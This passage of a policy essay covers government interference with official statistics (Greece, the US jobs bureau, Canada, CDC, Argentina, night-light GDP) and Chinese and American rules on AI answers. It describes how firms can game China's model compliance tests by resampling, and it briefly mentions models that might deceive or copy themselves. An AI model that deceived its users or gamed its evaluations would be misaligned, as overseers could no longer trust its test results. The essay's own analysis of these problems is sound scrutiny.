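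In 2017 an Athens court convicted Georgiou on a lesser charge, publishing the November figure without putting it to a vote of the board, and gave him a suspended sentence of two years. The European code of practice for statistics gives the head of an office sole responsibility for methods and releases, because a board that votes on a deficit figure can choose a convenient one. One argument for the court's view is that the figure had enormous consequences, and a board exists partly to stop one person from deciding such things alone. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece's highest court had denied Georgiou a fair hearing by not explaining why it refused to refer the question to the European Union's own court, but the ruling did not cover the statistics.

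Successive Greek governments told their critics that the courts were independent. They may have been, and nobody has produced an order from a minister. The reversal test is still useful because it can be applied to a whole state as well as to one official. The earlier figure of 3.7% was wrong by more than ten percentage points, while Georgiou's was right by Eurostat's rules, yet the earlier figure led to no comparable prosecution. Eurostat and Greece's creditors protected Georgiou's figure, which stood throughout, but they could not protect him. Any future head of the office will know what happened to him.

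### The American jobs figures

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, lowering June's from 147,000 to 14,000. Within hours President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and wrote that the figures were "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad. He had the power to dismiss her because the law gives a commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed" (American Statistical Association, *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer*, 2025).

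The White House's *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025) makes a more careful case, without the charge of rigging. It argues that the bureau repeatedly published figures that were too high and corrected them later, including a cut of 818,000 jobs for the year to March 2024, and that the Federal Reserve kept interest rates high because it relied on the first figures. It also lists security lapses. In 2024 the bureau put inflation data online half an hour early, and some Wall Street firms obtained a jobs revision by telephone before it was public. These lapses did occur, and the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Department of Labor, Office of Inspector General Finds BLS Reduced Risk* (2026) covers three of them. It concludes that the bureau has reduced the risk but has more to do.

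*Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that revisions are a normal part of the method. The bureau surveys employers and publishes a first estimate when about 60% of the responses are in. It revises that estimate twice as late replies bring the share to about 90%. Once a year it checks the result against unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs. The first estimate of a month's job growth has a margin of error of about 130,000 jobs either way. GAO found that the bureau met its own targets for the size of revisions from 2020 to 2025, though it loosened one target during the pandemic. Of the 14 outside experts GAO consulted, 12 considered the figures accurate enough for policy. GAO also found a weakness in the survey, which is that the share of employers who respond at all fell from 62% to 42% in ten years.

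A president could reasonably want new management for an agency with leaks and a falling response rate, but the charge of rigging is much weaker. According to the American Statistical Association, the commissioner has no part in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before release. Trump also said the bureau had inflated job numbers to help Kamala Harris win the 2024 election. But the bureau announced the 818,000 cut to its job count in August 2024, eleven weeks before the vote, when it could only hurt her.

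Econbrowser's *What other BLS commissioners should've been fired but weren't* (2025) comes close to running the reversal test. It uses Goldman Sachs figures, adjusted for the size of the workforce, to list six earlier commissioners who would have lost their jobs by the same standard. One of them, William Beach, served under Trump and kept his post. The comparison is imperfect because Beach was in charge during the pandemic, when nobody expected steady figures.

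The government's reaction a month later is better evidence. On 9 September 2025 the bureau estimated that it had overstated job growth in the year to March 2025 by 911,000, the largest such revision on record. Most of that year fell under President Joe Biden. The White House's *BLS Revisions Show President Trump Was Right — Again* (2025) presents the new figure as proof that the bureau was broken and that Biden's economy had been a disaster. The first claim is consistent with what the White House had said in August. The second depends on the revised figure being correct, but in August Trump had called similar revisions phony when they lowered job growth under him.

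Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had attacked the bureau. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September 2025 after some Republican senators objected. A longtime deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the bureau until 7 August 2026, when the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had worked there since 2015. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that there has been no evidence of data manipulation before or since the dismissal.

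The bureau has also continued to publish bad news. On the day of Matsumoto's confirmation, it reported that employers had cut 23,000 jobs in July and lowered its figures for May and June by 103,000, the largest such revision since the one that led to McEntarfer's firing. In December it reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The annual check against insurance records is stronger evidence against manipulation, because nearly every employer has to file those records with a state agency, and invented jobs would be missing from them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts the gap for March 2026 at 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%, compared with an average of 0.2% over the past ten years.

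The bureau's figures seem honest, but there are fewer of them and fewer people to check them. The government abolished three advisory committees the bureau had relied on. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and that it shrank the sample for its consumer price index and dropped about 350 producer price indexes because it lacked money. A 43-day government shutdown left October 2025 without an unemployment rate, the first gap in the bureau's history. Most of this was probably not aimed at any particular figure, and the bureau's funding was inadequate under both parties. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that a new rule removing job protection from officials who influence policy will also be applied to statisticians.

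At least 86 news outlets covered the dismissal in four days, and the American Statistical Association thinks the coverage probably contributed to the failure of Antoni's nomination. Quieter removals have met much less resistance. In 2005, under President George W. Bush, the head of the Bureau of Justice Statistics lost his post after refusing to alter a summary of findings on traffic stops. The association could find about eight articles about his removal.

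### Canada's long census form

Canada's government intervened before the data were collected. In 2010 Stephen Harper's Conservative government replaced the compulsory long census form, which went to one household in five, with a voluntary survey. The industry minister, Tony Clement, said that the state should not threaten people with jail for refusing to say how many bedrooms they had. After Clement implied that Statistics Canada supported the change, its head, Munir Sheikh, resigned and said publicly that a voluntary survey could not substitute for a compulsory one.

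The response rate fell from about 94% in 2006 to 69% in 2011. The government had tried to compensate by sending the survey to about one household in three. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises when some groups reply less often than others. If 10% of households are poor and half of them reply, compared with 71% of the rest, only about 7% of the responding households will be poor, however many forms are sent. Statistics Canada judged the results too unreliable to publish for 1,128 of 4,567 municipalities and similar areas.

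A Liberal government restored the compulsory form in time for 2016, when about 98% of households responded. In 2017 Parliament removed the threat of jail and gave the chief statistician authority over methods. Harper's government could have addressed its objection to jail by removing that penalty. Sheikh's successor, Wayne Smith, resigned under the Liberals in 2016 because he believed his agency had lost its independence by having to depend on a central government computer service.

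The reversal test is of little use here because Clement objected to compulsion, and nothing suggests that he would have kept the form if he had expected more flattering answers. Critics suspected that the government wanted to know less about poverty, but they had no proof, and a government can badly damage a measurement while acting on a principle it sincerely holds.

### The American disease agency's weekly report

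The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes its findings on outbreaks and other health threats in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. In August 2020 Paul Alexander, an adviser to the health department's chief spokesman, Michael Caputo, accused the CDC of writing "hit pieces on the administration" about Covid-19 and asked it to stop all issues of the journal until he could edit them. Caputo defended reviewing the reports as a guard against officials with ulterior motives. The CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told Congress that the journal's integrity was intact and later said he had told staff to ignore Alexander. The journal continued to publish, but a report on prescriptions of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug Trump had promoted, came out late.

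In January 2025 the pressure was more effective. The health department ordered its agencies to pause outside communications, and the CDC missed a weekly issue for the first time, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations minority staff's *Trump Administration Attacks on Scientific Integrity* (2025). Officials said the new administration needed time to hire people to oversee the agencies' announcements. New governments often want to check what agencies publish in their name, and an order that pauses all outside communications appears to pass the reversal test.

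CBS News' *Trump officials exerting unprecedented control over CDC scientific journal* reports that as the pause began to lift, appointees still refused to release three finished studies of bird flu. They reportedly told the journal to find research on wildfires instead, days after Trump had criticised California's Democratic governor over fires there. CBS News relied mostly on unnamed officials, but the head of a veterinary association that had worked on one of the studies confirmed the delay on the record. The journal's published fire studies were genuine research, and the reportedly stalled bird flu studies began to appear in February. The harm was that findings were delayed by some weeks during an outbreak, and that appointees were now known to be able to choose the journal's topics.

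### Allegations from both American parties

The Senate document lists 57 instances in which, according to Democratic staff, the Trump administration undermined science in its first eight months. Only about ten concern suppressed findings or lost data. Many of the others, such as leaving the World Health Organization or cancelling a vaccine contract, are policies that may be bad but that a government can adopt without suppressing or altering evidence.

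The stronger cases include a measles forecast that CDC leaders withheld in March 2025, during an outbreak in Texas. The forecast showed a high risk where vaccination was low. A spokesperson said it contained nothing new for the public, but it was based partly on new data from the outbreak. Officials also removed pages and data from health websites, then agreed in September to restore them after several lawsuits. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, saying that only a "clean sweep" would restore public confidence. More than 100 science advisory committees have been closed in all, according to the journal *Nature*. Asked about the closures, the White House said the committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*.

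Republicans make a similar complaint about the origin of Covid-19. In May 2026 James Erdman, a senior officer of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), testified to a Senate committee chaired by the Republican Rand Paul. In *Written Testimony of James E. Erdman III* (2026), he alleges that intelligence managers consistently favoured a natural origin over a laboratory accident, against the views of their own experts, and that the CIA retaliated against analysts who disagreed. He also alleges that Anthony Fauci, then the government's leading infectious disease scientist, steered officials towards a list of experts, many of whom had received funding from his institute.

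Fauci told Congress in 2024 that he left the question of origin to the experts and had not, to his knowledge, briefed an intelligence agency on viral research. Erdman says this is untrue. The CIA had by then changed its position, saying in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely.

Erdman testified under oath and had seen internal emails. He says that in one of them, a senior officer offered to write a paper supporting natural origin while admitting that this was not standard practice. If the email reads as he describes, it is good evidence of unequal treatment. But Erdman concedes that he could not find out why CIA analysts did not endorse a laboratory origin in 2021, because the agency refused him the documents. The suppression was incomplete, since the report President Biden received that August included the FBI's judgement that a laboratory incident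 was the more likely cause. Erdman also praised doctors for "curing COVID-19" with cheap alternative drugs, a claim that large trials did not support. This is a reason to trust him less on the science than on the emails.

Both sets of allegations come from interested parties. Democratic staff examined only a Republican administration, and Erdman was working for a task force that Trump's intelligence director had set up to expose earlier misconduct. His complaint about withheld documents is a partial exception, because it is against the CIA under Trump's own appointee.

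### The "gold standard science" order

Trump presented his May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, as a remedy for politicised research. It requires federal science to be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and free of conflicts of interest, among other things. It also tells agencies to restore the scientific integrity policies they had before Biden took office. It puts a senior appointee in each agency in charge of alleged violations, and that appointee can correct scientific information and refer staff for discipline. The order covers federal agencies generally, including NIST, where the government's AI testers work.

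The case for the order is serious. In 2015 a large project repeated 100 published psychology experiments and got a statistically significant result in only about 36% of them. The order also cites an embarrassing episode from the Biden years, when the CDC adopted wording from a teachers' union in its guidance on reopening schools. Supporters add that scientists who advise on public policy should answer to someone voters can remove.

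The thousands of scientists who signed an open letter against the order objected to political appointees deciding who had violated the standard of reproducibility, though few objected to the standard itself. Nobody can repeat an oil spill or rerun a study that followed people for forty years, so an appointee could reject such evidence as irreproducible. Every honest study also reports some uncertainty, which an appointee could easily cite to call an unwelcome study insufficient. Outsiders would then face the difficulty Elliott describes in telling whether that reason was genuine.

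How officials enforce the order will therefore matter more than its wording. The first test was a report on children's health that a commission under Kennedy published the day before Trump signed the order. The report cited studies that did not appear to exist. The health department revised at least 18 citations, and the White House press secretary attributed the problems to formatting. The White House would probably not have given the same explanation if a government climate report had cited nonexistent papers.

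## Statistical checks that expose false official figures

Outsiders can sometimes show that an official figure is false without knowing why anyone falsified it. To do this, they need a second measure, outside the government's control, of the same thing or of something that moves closely with it. The annual comparison of American jobs figures with insurance records is a weaker check because government agencies hold both.

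When an official figure and a second measure disagree, either could be wrong. A researcher therefore has to test the second measure in places where people have less reason to doubt the official figure. If the two agree there and differ only where people suspect interference, the error is probably not in the second measure.

### Supermarket prices in Argentina

In *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) tested Argentina's inflation figures against prices on supermarket websites. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, a program recorded the price of every product on one supermarket's website in each of five countries. It collected about 11,560 prices a day from Argentina's largest chain.

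Cavallo turned the prices into an index in much the same way as a statistics office would. Within each category of goods, such as milk, he divided each product's price by its price the day before and took the geometric mean of the ratios. If one brand of milk rises 10% and another stays the same, the mean is √(1.10 × 1.00) = 1.049, a rise of 4.9%. Multiplying the daily means together gives an index for milk. He then averaged the categories using the official index's own weights, so different weights could not explain a disagreement with the government. (Venezuela was an exception, because the products there would not fit the official categories.)

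The other four countries were the controls. Average annual inflation for food, drink and household goods came out as follows.

| Country | Online prices | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4.72% | 5.91% |
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Colombia | 4.88% | 3.73% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

In the control countries, the online inflation figure differed from the official one by at most two percentage points, sometimes above it and sometimes below. In Argentina, the online figure was nearly twelve points higher. Inflation was even faster in Venezuela, one of the controls, so the method does not fail just because prices rise quickly.

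A gap of this size compounds. Over three years, inflation of 8% a year raises prices by 26% (1.08³ = 1.26), while 20% a year raises them by 73% (1.20³ = 1.73). A worker whose wage rose 8% a year while prices rose 20% could buy 27% less after three years.

The government's complaint about small samples did not apply to Cavallo, but his prices came from only one chain in Buenos Aires. That chain had 28% of the market, though, and official price collectors also worked only in that city. Cavallo also tried a small online grocer with richer customers and again found much higher inflation than the government reported.

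Cavallo tested whether official inflation was low because the index relied heavily on price-controlled goods, which would have been an innocent explanation. Shops labelled these goods on their websites, so he could track the 597 products that were controlled at some point. Their prices jumped when the controls lapsed and rose about as fast as other prices over the whole period. He also rebuilt the government's basic food basket from 45 matching products. Its cost rose 91% by March 2011, compared with 31% in the official version. Finally, he kept only the product with the lowest inflation in each narrow category, a selection no statistician could have made in advance. Even then, annual inflation was often twice the official rate.

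Cavallo's evidence on how the government altered the index is weaker. Official and online inflation rose and fell together, and the monthly figures matched more closely in Argentina than in any of the comparison countries. When he cut each day's online inflation to a third, the result closely resembled the official index. He suspects that somebody changed the total at the end of the process, when only a handful of people would see it, but he calls the method an open question. During a farmers' strike in March 2008, the online cost of the food basket jumped while the official cost hardly moved, which doesn't fit a simple one-third rule. His test of goods under price controls also can't rule out that the government recorded controlled prices as real ones, because the test used the prices that shops posted.

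A price index that understates inflation can also exaggerate economic growth, because statisticians remove inflation from growth in the value of what a country produces (GDP). The Argentine government used a separate, less-watched price measure for this, and from 2007 that measure rose faster than the well-known consumer index, contradicting it. Cavallo points out that with the consumer index, growth would have exceeded 10% for several years, which the government could not have defended. Using online prices instead, he estimated growth of 0.5% in the year to March 2011, compared with the official 10%. This estimate is rough, since supermarket goods are a small part of an economy.

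### Night lights and reported growth

Economists can't observe a country's output directly, so they have looked for visible things that grow with it, such as the light that satellites record at night. Richer places generally light more streets and buildings, and a finance ministry can't easily alter the images.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used night lights to look for exaggerated growth in authoritarian countries. According to a summary under the same title from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, he combined satellite data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with World Bank figures for GDP and with ratings of political freedom from Freedom House, an American organisation. In its basic form, his regression is

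ln *GDP* = *b* ln *L* + *c A* + *d* (*A* × ln *L*) + country effect + year effect + error,

where *L* is the amount of light and *A* is a score that rises as a country becomes less free. The country effect absorbs lasting differences between countries, such as size, and the year effect absorbs anything that changes everywhere at once, such as a new satellite. Because GDP and light are in logarithms, *b* is an elasticity, the percentage by which reported GDP grows when light grows by 1%. For a country with score *A*, the elasticity is *b* + *d A*. If *d* is above zero, the same growth in light goes with more reported growth in less free countries.

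Suppose the elasticity is 0.3 in a democracy and 0.405 in a dictatorship. If light grows by 10% in both, the democracy reports growth of about 3% and the dictatorship about 4%. If light follows real output equally well in both, the dictatorship has overstated its growth by 0.405/0.3 − 1, or 35%.

Martinez found that autocracies overstate growth by about 35%. True growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%, and after ten years the economy would seem to have grown by 69% when it had grown by 48%. The size of the exaggeration is less certain than its direction. In a 2018 version of the paper, which covered fewer countries and years, Martinez estimated 15% to 30% for the most authoritarian governments. Magee and Doces, in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, had used lights in a different way and found that dictatorships overstate growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year. When true growth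 is 4%, Martinez's 35% amounts to 1.4 points, near the top of that range.

### Do lights follow output equally well everywhere?

The calculation fails if light and output are related differently in autocracies for reasons other than false reporting. For example, a government might build factories that produce a lot and emit little light, or bring electricity to villages that remain poor. Martinez checked many such differences, including the mix of industries, urbanisation, access to electricity, income and the quality of the statistics office. None explained his result.

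He also looked at when the excess appears, which is better evidence. It is larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. Among countries initially eligible for grants and cheap loans from the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, it appears only after national income has passed the limit for that aid. Below the limit, a government that exaggerated its income would have risked losing the aid. The excess also shows up in investment and government spending, which the government itself reports, but not in exports or imports, which trading partners also record. Factories and village electricity can't easily explain all of these patterns. Some of the comparisons are still imperfect, since a country that has just outgrown aid is probably changing in other ways too.

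Later work casts doubt on how reliably night lights track GDP. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, found that the elasticity between the two varies with the size of the area, the period, the satellite and whether the area is urban. In American counties, GDP growth was correlated with growth in the lit area but hardly at all with changes in brightness. They also recalculated the results of a 2012 study by Henderson and colleagues, on which Martinez had modelled his early version. After removing the effect of the calendar year, they found that lights explained 21% of the variation in GDP within countries, compared with 77% in the original.

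Gibson and colleagues mainly criticised economists who take an elasticity from one setting and use it in another, which Martinez does not do. Noisy data would make dictators look dishonest only if the noise differed between dictatorships and democracies, which it might. American lights are fading while the economy grows, and if efficient lamps spread first in rich democracies, the elasticity there would fall and honest autocracies would appear to exaggerate. Martinez's finding that income does not explain the result is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out. Regan (2025) provides a series for 1992 to 2023 that corrects for light spilling into neighbouring areas, differences between satellites and sensors that cannot register the brightest places. Rerunning the regression on that series would test this further by showing how much of the 35% depends on these faults.

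The comparison also uses democracies as its standard. Martinez explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance* that he set his baseline from those with reliable figures. If democracies also exaggerate, 35% is only the difference between the two groups. A working paper by Chan, of Queensland University of Technology, suggests that they sometimes do. An overstatement of about 1% relative to lights tended to precede a rise of 0.5% in support for the governing party. But the figures may have been accurate, with voters rewarding real growth that the satellites missed.

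### What a gap cannot prove

Neither method identifies who altered a figure. Martinez notes evidence that provincial officials in China exaggerate the growth they report to the national government, so leaders in Beijing may themselves be misled. A comparison with lights would show the same excess whether a governor or a prime minister was responsible. *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (2024), which compares official GDP with lights in 195 countries, finds larger gaps where government is more decentralised. This would be consistent with local officials inflating their figures, but the study infers manipulation from the gap rather than observing it directly.

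The 35% is also an average over many countries and years, so it can't show that a particular country lied in a particular year. Officially, China's economy in 2008 was more than 3.3 times its 1992 size, and Martinez's 2018 correction reduces that to about 2.4 times. Other economists have found no exaggeration in China's figures, or even some understatement, and an average for authoritarian governments can't show who is right. Cavallo's comparison is much stronger evidence about a single country because he measured the same kind of prices as the government did. Online and official inflation often differed in individual months even in the control countries, so a one-month gap in Argentina would have meant little, but the gap there lasted more than three years.

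### A second instrument for AI tests

Outsiders checking a government's AI tests would need access to the same model, just as Cavallo and the Argentine government both priced groceries in Buenos Aires. If officials test the model by itself and outsiders test the public product, their scores may differ even if both are correct. Open-weight models largely solve this problem, because anyone can test the same file. For other models, the company has to let outsiders use the version that officials tested. The outsiders would also need to test several models in whose results the government has no stake, as controls. If the two sets of scores agreed on those models and differed only on a favoured domestic model, the outside test probably wouldn't be the cause of the difference.

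The questions would have to stay secret until the test was over. A developer who knows them can train a model to answer them, and an official who knows them can press for changes, much as anyone with INDEC's list of shops could have put pressure on the shops. Secrecy also prevents others from judging whether the questions are fair, but testers can reduce this problem by publishing their method at the start and their questions after retiring them. Inflación Verdadera, the website where Cavallo published his early indexes, used the statistics office's own methods from before 2007, so readers could know the method without knowing which shops were used. AI testers also reveal their questions to a company whenever they send them to a model on its servers, so they need either their own copy of the model or an enforceable promise that the company will not keep the questions.

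Independent AI testers would need funding that the government doesn't control. Several Argentine provinces published inflation figures that contradicted the national ones, but they depended heavily on taxes that the federal government passed on to them. Cavallo reports that seven announced they would stop publishing. He was working at an American university, out of the government's reach, and a private company, PriceStats, later took over his index. AI testers who replaced government grants with payments from developers would still depend on someone with a stake in the results.

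## Legal texts: what China and the United States require of AI answers

China and the United States have both put in writing what they want from AI answers, so outsiders can read the rules instead of inferring pressure from its effects.

### China's content rule

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven government bodies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, along with "fake and harmful information". It also requires providers to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and copyright, and make answers more accurate.

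Article 9 makes the provider responsible for an answer as its producer, so a company can't blame the user who asked. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the measures don't define. Most generative models need the regulator's approval before release, according to a 2024 Wall Street Journal article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. Companies and universities that develop models without offering them to the mainland public are exempt.

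### The test standard

A technical standard sets out how to test compliance with Article 4. The national cybersecurity standards committee issued the first version, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The T in GB/T stands for the Chinese word for "recommended", so the standard is formally voluntary. But its stated purposes include supporting the filing system, so a company that needs a filing has good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

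The standard defines a safe answer as one free of 31 risks. Eight come under socialist core values and largely repeat the bans in Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, seven are harms to individuals, and two are inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine. A model's safety score therefore combines how well it protects people's privacy with how well it protects the state's image, and the total doesn't show where the model failed.

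| What the tester checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
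| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The 5% error limit allows 25 errors if a tester uses all 500 questions on a refusal list, and 15 with the minimum sample of 300. A company can exploit even these narrow margins because the 2024 version lets it carry out the assessment itself, provided that senior managers sign the report. If its model refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse, the model will average 21 errors per sample of 300, but by chance it will make 15 or fewer in about one sample in ten. A company that keeps drawing samples will therefore eventually get a pass.

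The rules give companies more leeway in composing the lists than in meeting the pass marks. The list of questions to answer must include at least 20 on each of thirteen subjects, including China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". If a company wrote only the minimum on history for a list of 500, its model could refuse all 20 of those questions, or 4% of the list, and still pass as long as it refused no more than five others.

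Whoever writes the two lists therefore decides which political questions a model should answer. The question of why so many people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961 could go on the list of questions to answer, under history, where a refusal counts as an error, or on the list of questions to refuse, as a threat to the nation's image, where an answer counts as an error. The standard's main text limits refusals to questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and requires models to answer everything else, but somebody still has to decide what is obvious. Under the standard, the company writes its own lists and must update them at least monthly.

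The limit on refusals is liberal in one way. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reports that the regulator set it to stop chatbots from avoiding all political topics. Without it, a company's safest course would be to train its model to say nothing about China. But a model that must answer a question about China's political system must also avoid harming the nation's image. Together, the two requirements encourage companies to build models that give the official answer, as three Chinese chatbots did in the tests described in *Controlling information in the age of AI*.

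### Limits on training data

The standard also covers training data. Before collecting text from a source, which can be a whole website, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not use the source. This rule can exclude a lot of harmless text. If 60 of the 1,000 pages on a foreign newspaper's website contain such information, the source is over the limit and the company can't use the other 940 pages either. The company must then filter the text it does collect, using keywords, software classifiers and manual checks. Its keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks under socialist core values, and the company must update it every week.

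The standard requires a company that uses foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but does not define "reasonably". In the translation, "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so the requirement applies to much of the uncensored writing in Chinese.

The 2025 standard drops two rules from the 2024 version. One barred companies from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, and the other required anyone building on another company's model to choose one already filed with the regulator. Their removal probably changes less than it seems, because most blocked political material would fail the content filter anyway. The Georgetown University centre that translated the 2025 standard doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter demands on training data, given how quickly competing Chinese companies replace their models.

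### The regulator's own test

The regulator also tests models directly. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports, citing the Financial Times, that ByteDance, Alibaba and others had to submit their models for government testing. Many of the questions concerned politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. Officials also examined training data and safety procedures.

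Companies seem to prepare for this test with far more questions than the published minimum. In 2024, sources told the Wall Street Journal that companies each used 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, roughly half of them political. One company, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, described "a bit of guessing and adjusting" and passed on its second attempt after a months-long process. By late 2025, agencies were coaching companies for the test, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, but they are consistent with one another and with the published standard.

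A company that does not know exactly which answers are prohibited will probably train its model to avoid permitted ones as well. Even a quite moderate official list of questions could have this effect.

The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the names of the services that pass its filing process. Its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, including 133 added in September and October. Another 955 applications that use already filed models had completed a simpler registration with local offices. The notice doesn't include scores or the number of rejections, so readers can tell that a model passed, but not how narrowly, on what questions, or after how many attempts.

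Staffing rules add a milder form of pressure. The 2025 standard requires companies to train and test the people who label data, including on the relevant laws, and to employ monitors who keep up with national policy.

### Enforcement and later changes

On 30 April 2025 the regulator began a three-month campaign against the abuse of AI. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China Launches Special Campaign* describes a first phase aimed at unlawful AI applications and missing labels, and a second aimed at rumours, false information and pornography. By 20 June officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items and closed more than 3,700 accounts, according to *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN. Its examples of abuse are face-swapping, voice-cloning and unlabelled AI content, which most governments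 would want to restrict, but the totals don't separate these from political content such as jokes.

A second campaign, this one four months long, began a year later. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) says it also covered whether models were registered, how companies reviewed safety and how secure their training data were. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports, reports that 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps were removed or penalised.

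China has also added rules that have little to do with politics. Since 15 July 2026, it has required AI companions that offer lasting emotional contact to warn users who become dependent on them, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Ordinary question-answering assistants are exempt.

China is also revising its general rules for internet services. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China released a draft for comment with its *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026). The draft places internet services under the leadership of the Communist Party and requires people who work in them to keep to the "correct political direction". Its list of banned content includes incitement to illegal assembly, denial of the deeds of heroes and martyrs, and misleading information that disrupts social order. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见*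 (2026) summarises a new section on AI, which would forbid providers from forcing AI services on users or using algorithms to disrupt online opinion.

### China's case, and the replies to it

The Chinese government's case for regulating AI answers begins with public order. A chatbot can produce a false rumour, a cloned voice or an incitement to ethnic violence in seconds and repeat it to millions of people. China already holds websites and publishers to content rules, and it would be odd to exempt chatbots, which can produce the same content faster. The authorities have added AI to the national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Magzter. The 2024 standard also told providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make a biological weapon.

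The second argument is that a sovereign country may decide what companies offer its public, as most countries do for broadcasting and medicines. Under Article 20, foreign services that break the rules face technical blocking, so they can't escape obligations that domestic companies bear. The government can also fairly say it has tried to limit the rules' drawbacks. Article 3 commits it to "tolerant and cautious" regulation, the standard restricts needless refusals, and Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials fear too much control would leave China behind.

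Much of this is persuasive about fraud, violence and weapons, but it does not justify the political clauses, because the ban on harming the nation's image has no exception for true statements. The reversal test shows that an accurate answer that embarrasses the government may be a violation, while an inaccurate answer that flatters it breaks the ban on false information only if it is also "harmful". The standard requires companies to work on accuracy, but it sets several pass marks for political safety and none for accuracy in ordinary services, so a company with limited time will put political safety first.

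The sovereignty argument is also incomplete. It explains why the Chinese state, rather than a foreign company, should set the rules, but not why the state should be able to use them to protect its own reputation. Chinese readers have as much interest as anyone in learning that an official figure is wrong.

### The American order and memo

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not bend its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

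In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), also known as M-26-04 and dated 11 December 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to carry out the order. The document restates the second principle without the words "such as DEI", so the principle applies as readily to a model that favours conservative dogmas as to one that favours progressive ones.

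The memo requires every vendor to provide a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores (a "model card" or similar), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Most large developers already publish the first three. An agency that wants more can ask for the model's standing instructions, what its filters block, and the methods and results of any bias tests. The memo suggests, for example, testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding the model's parameters where they can.

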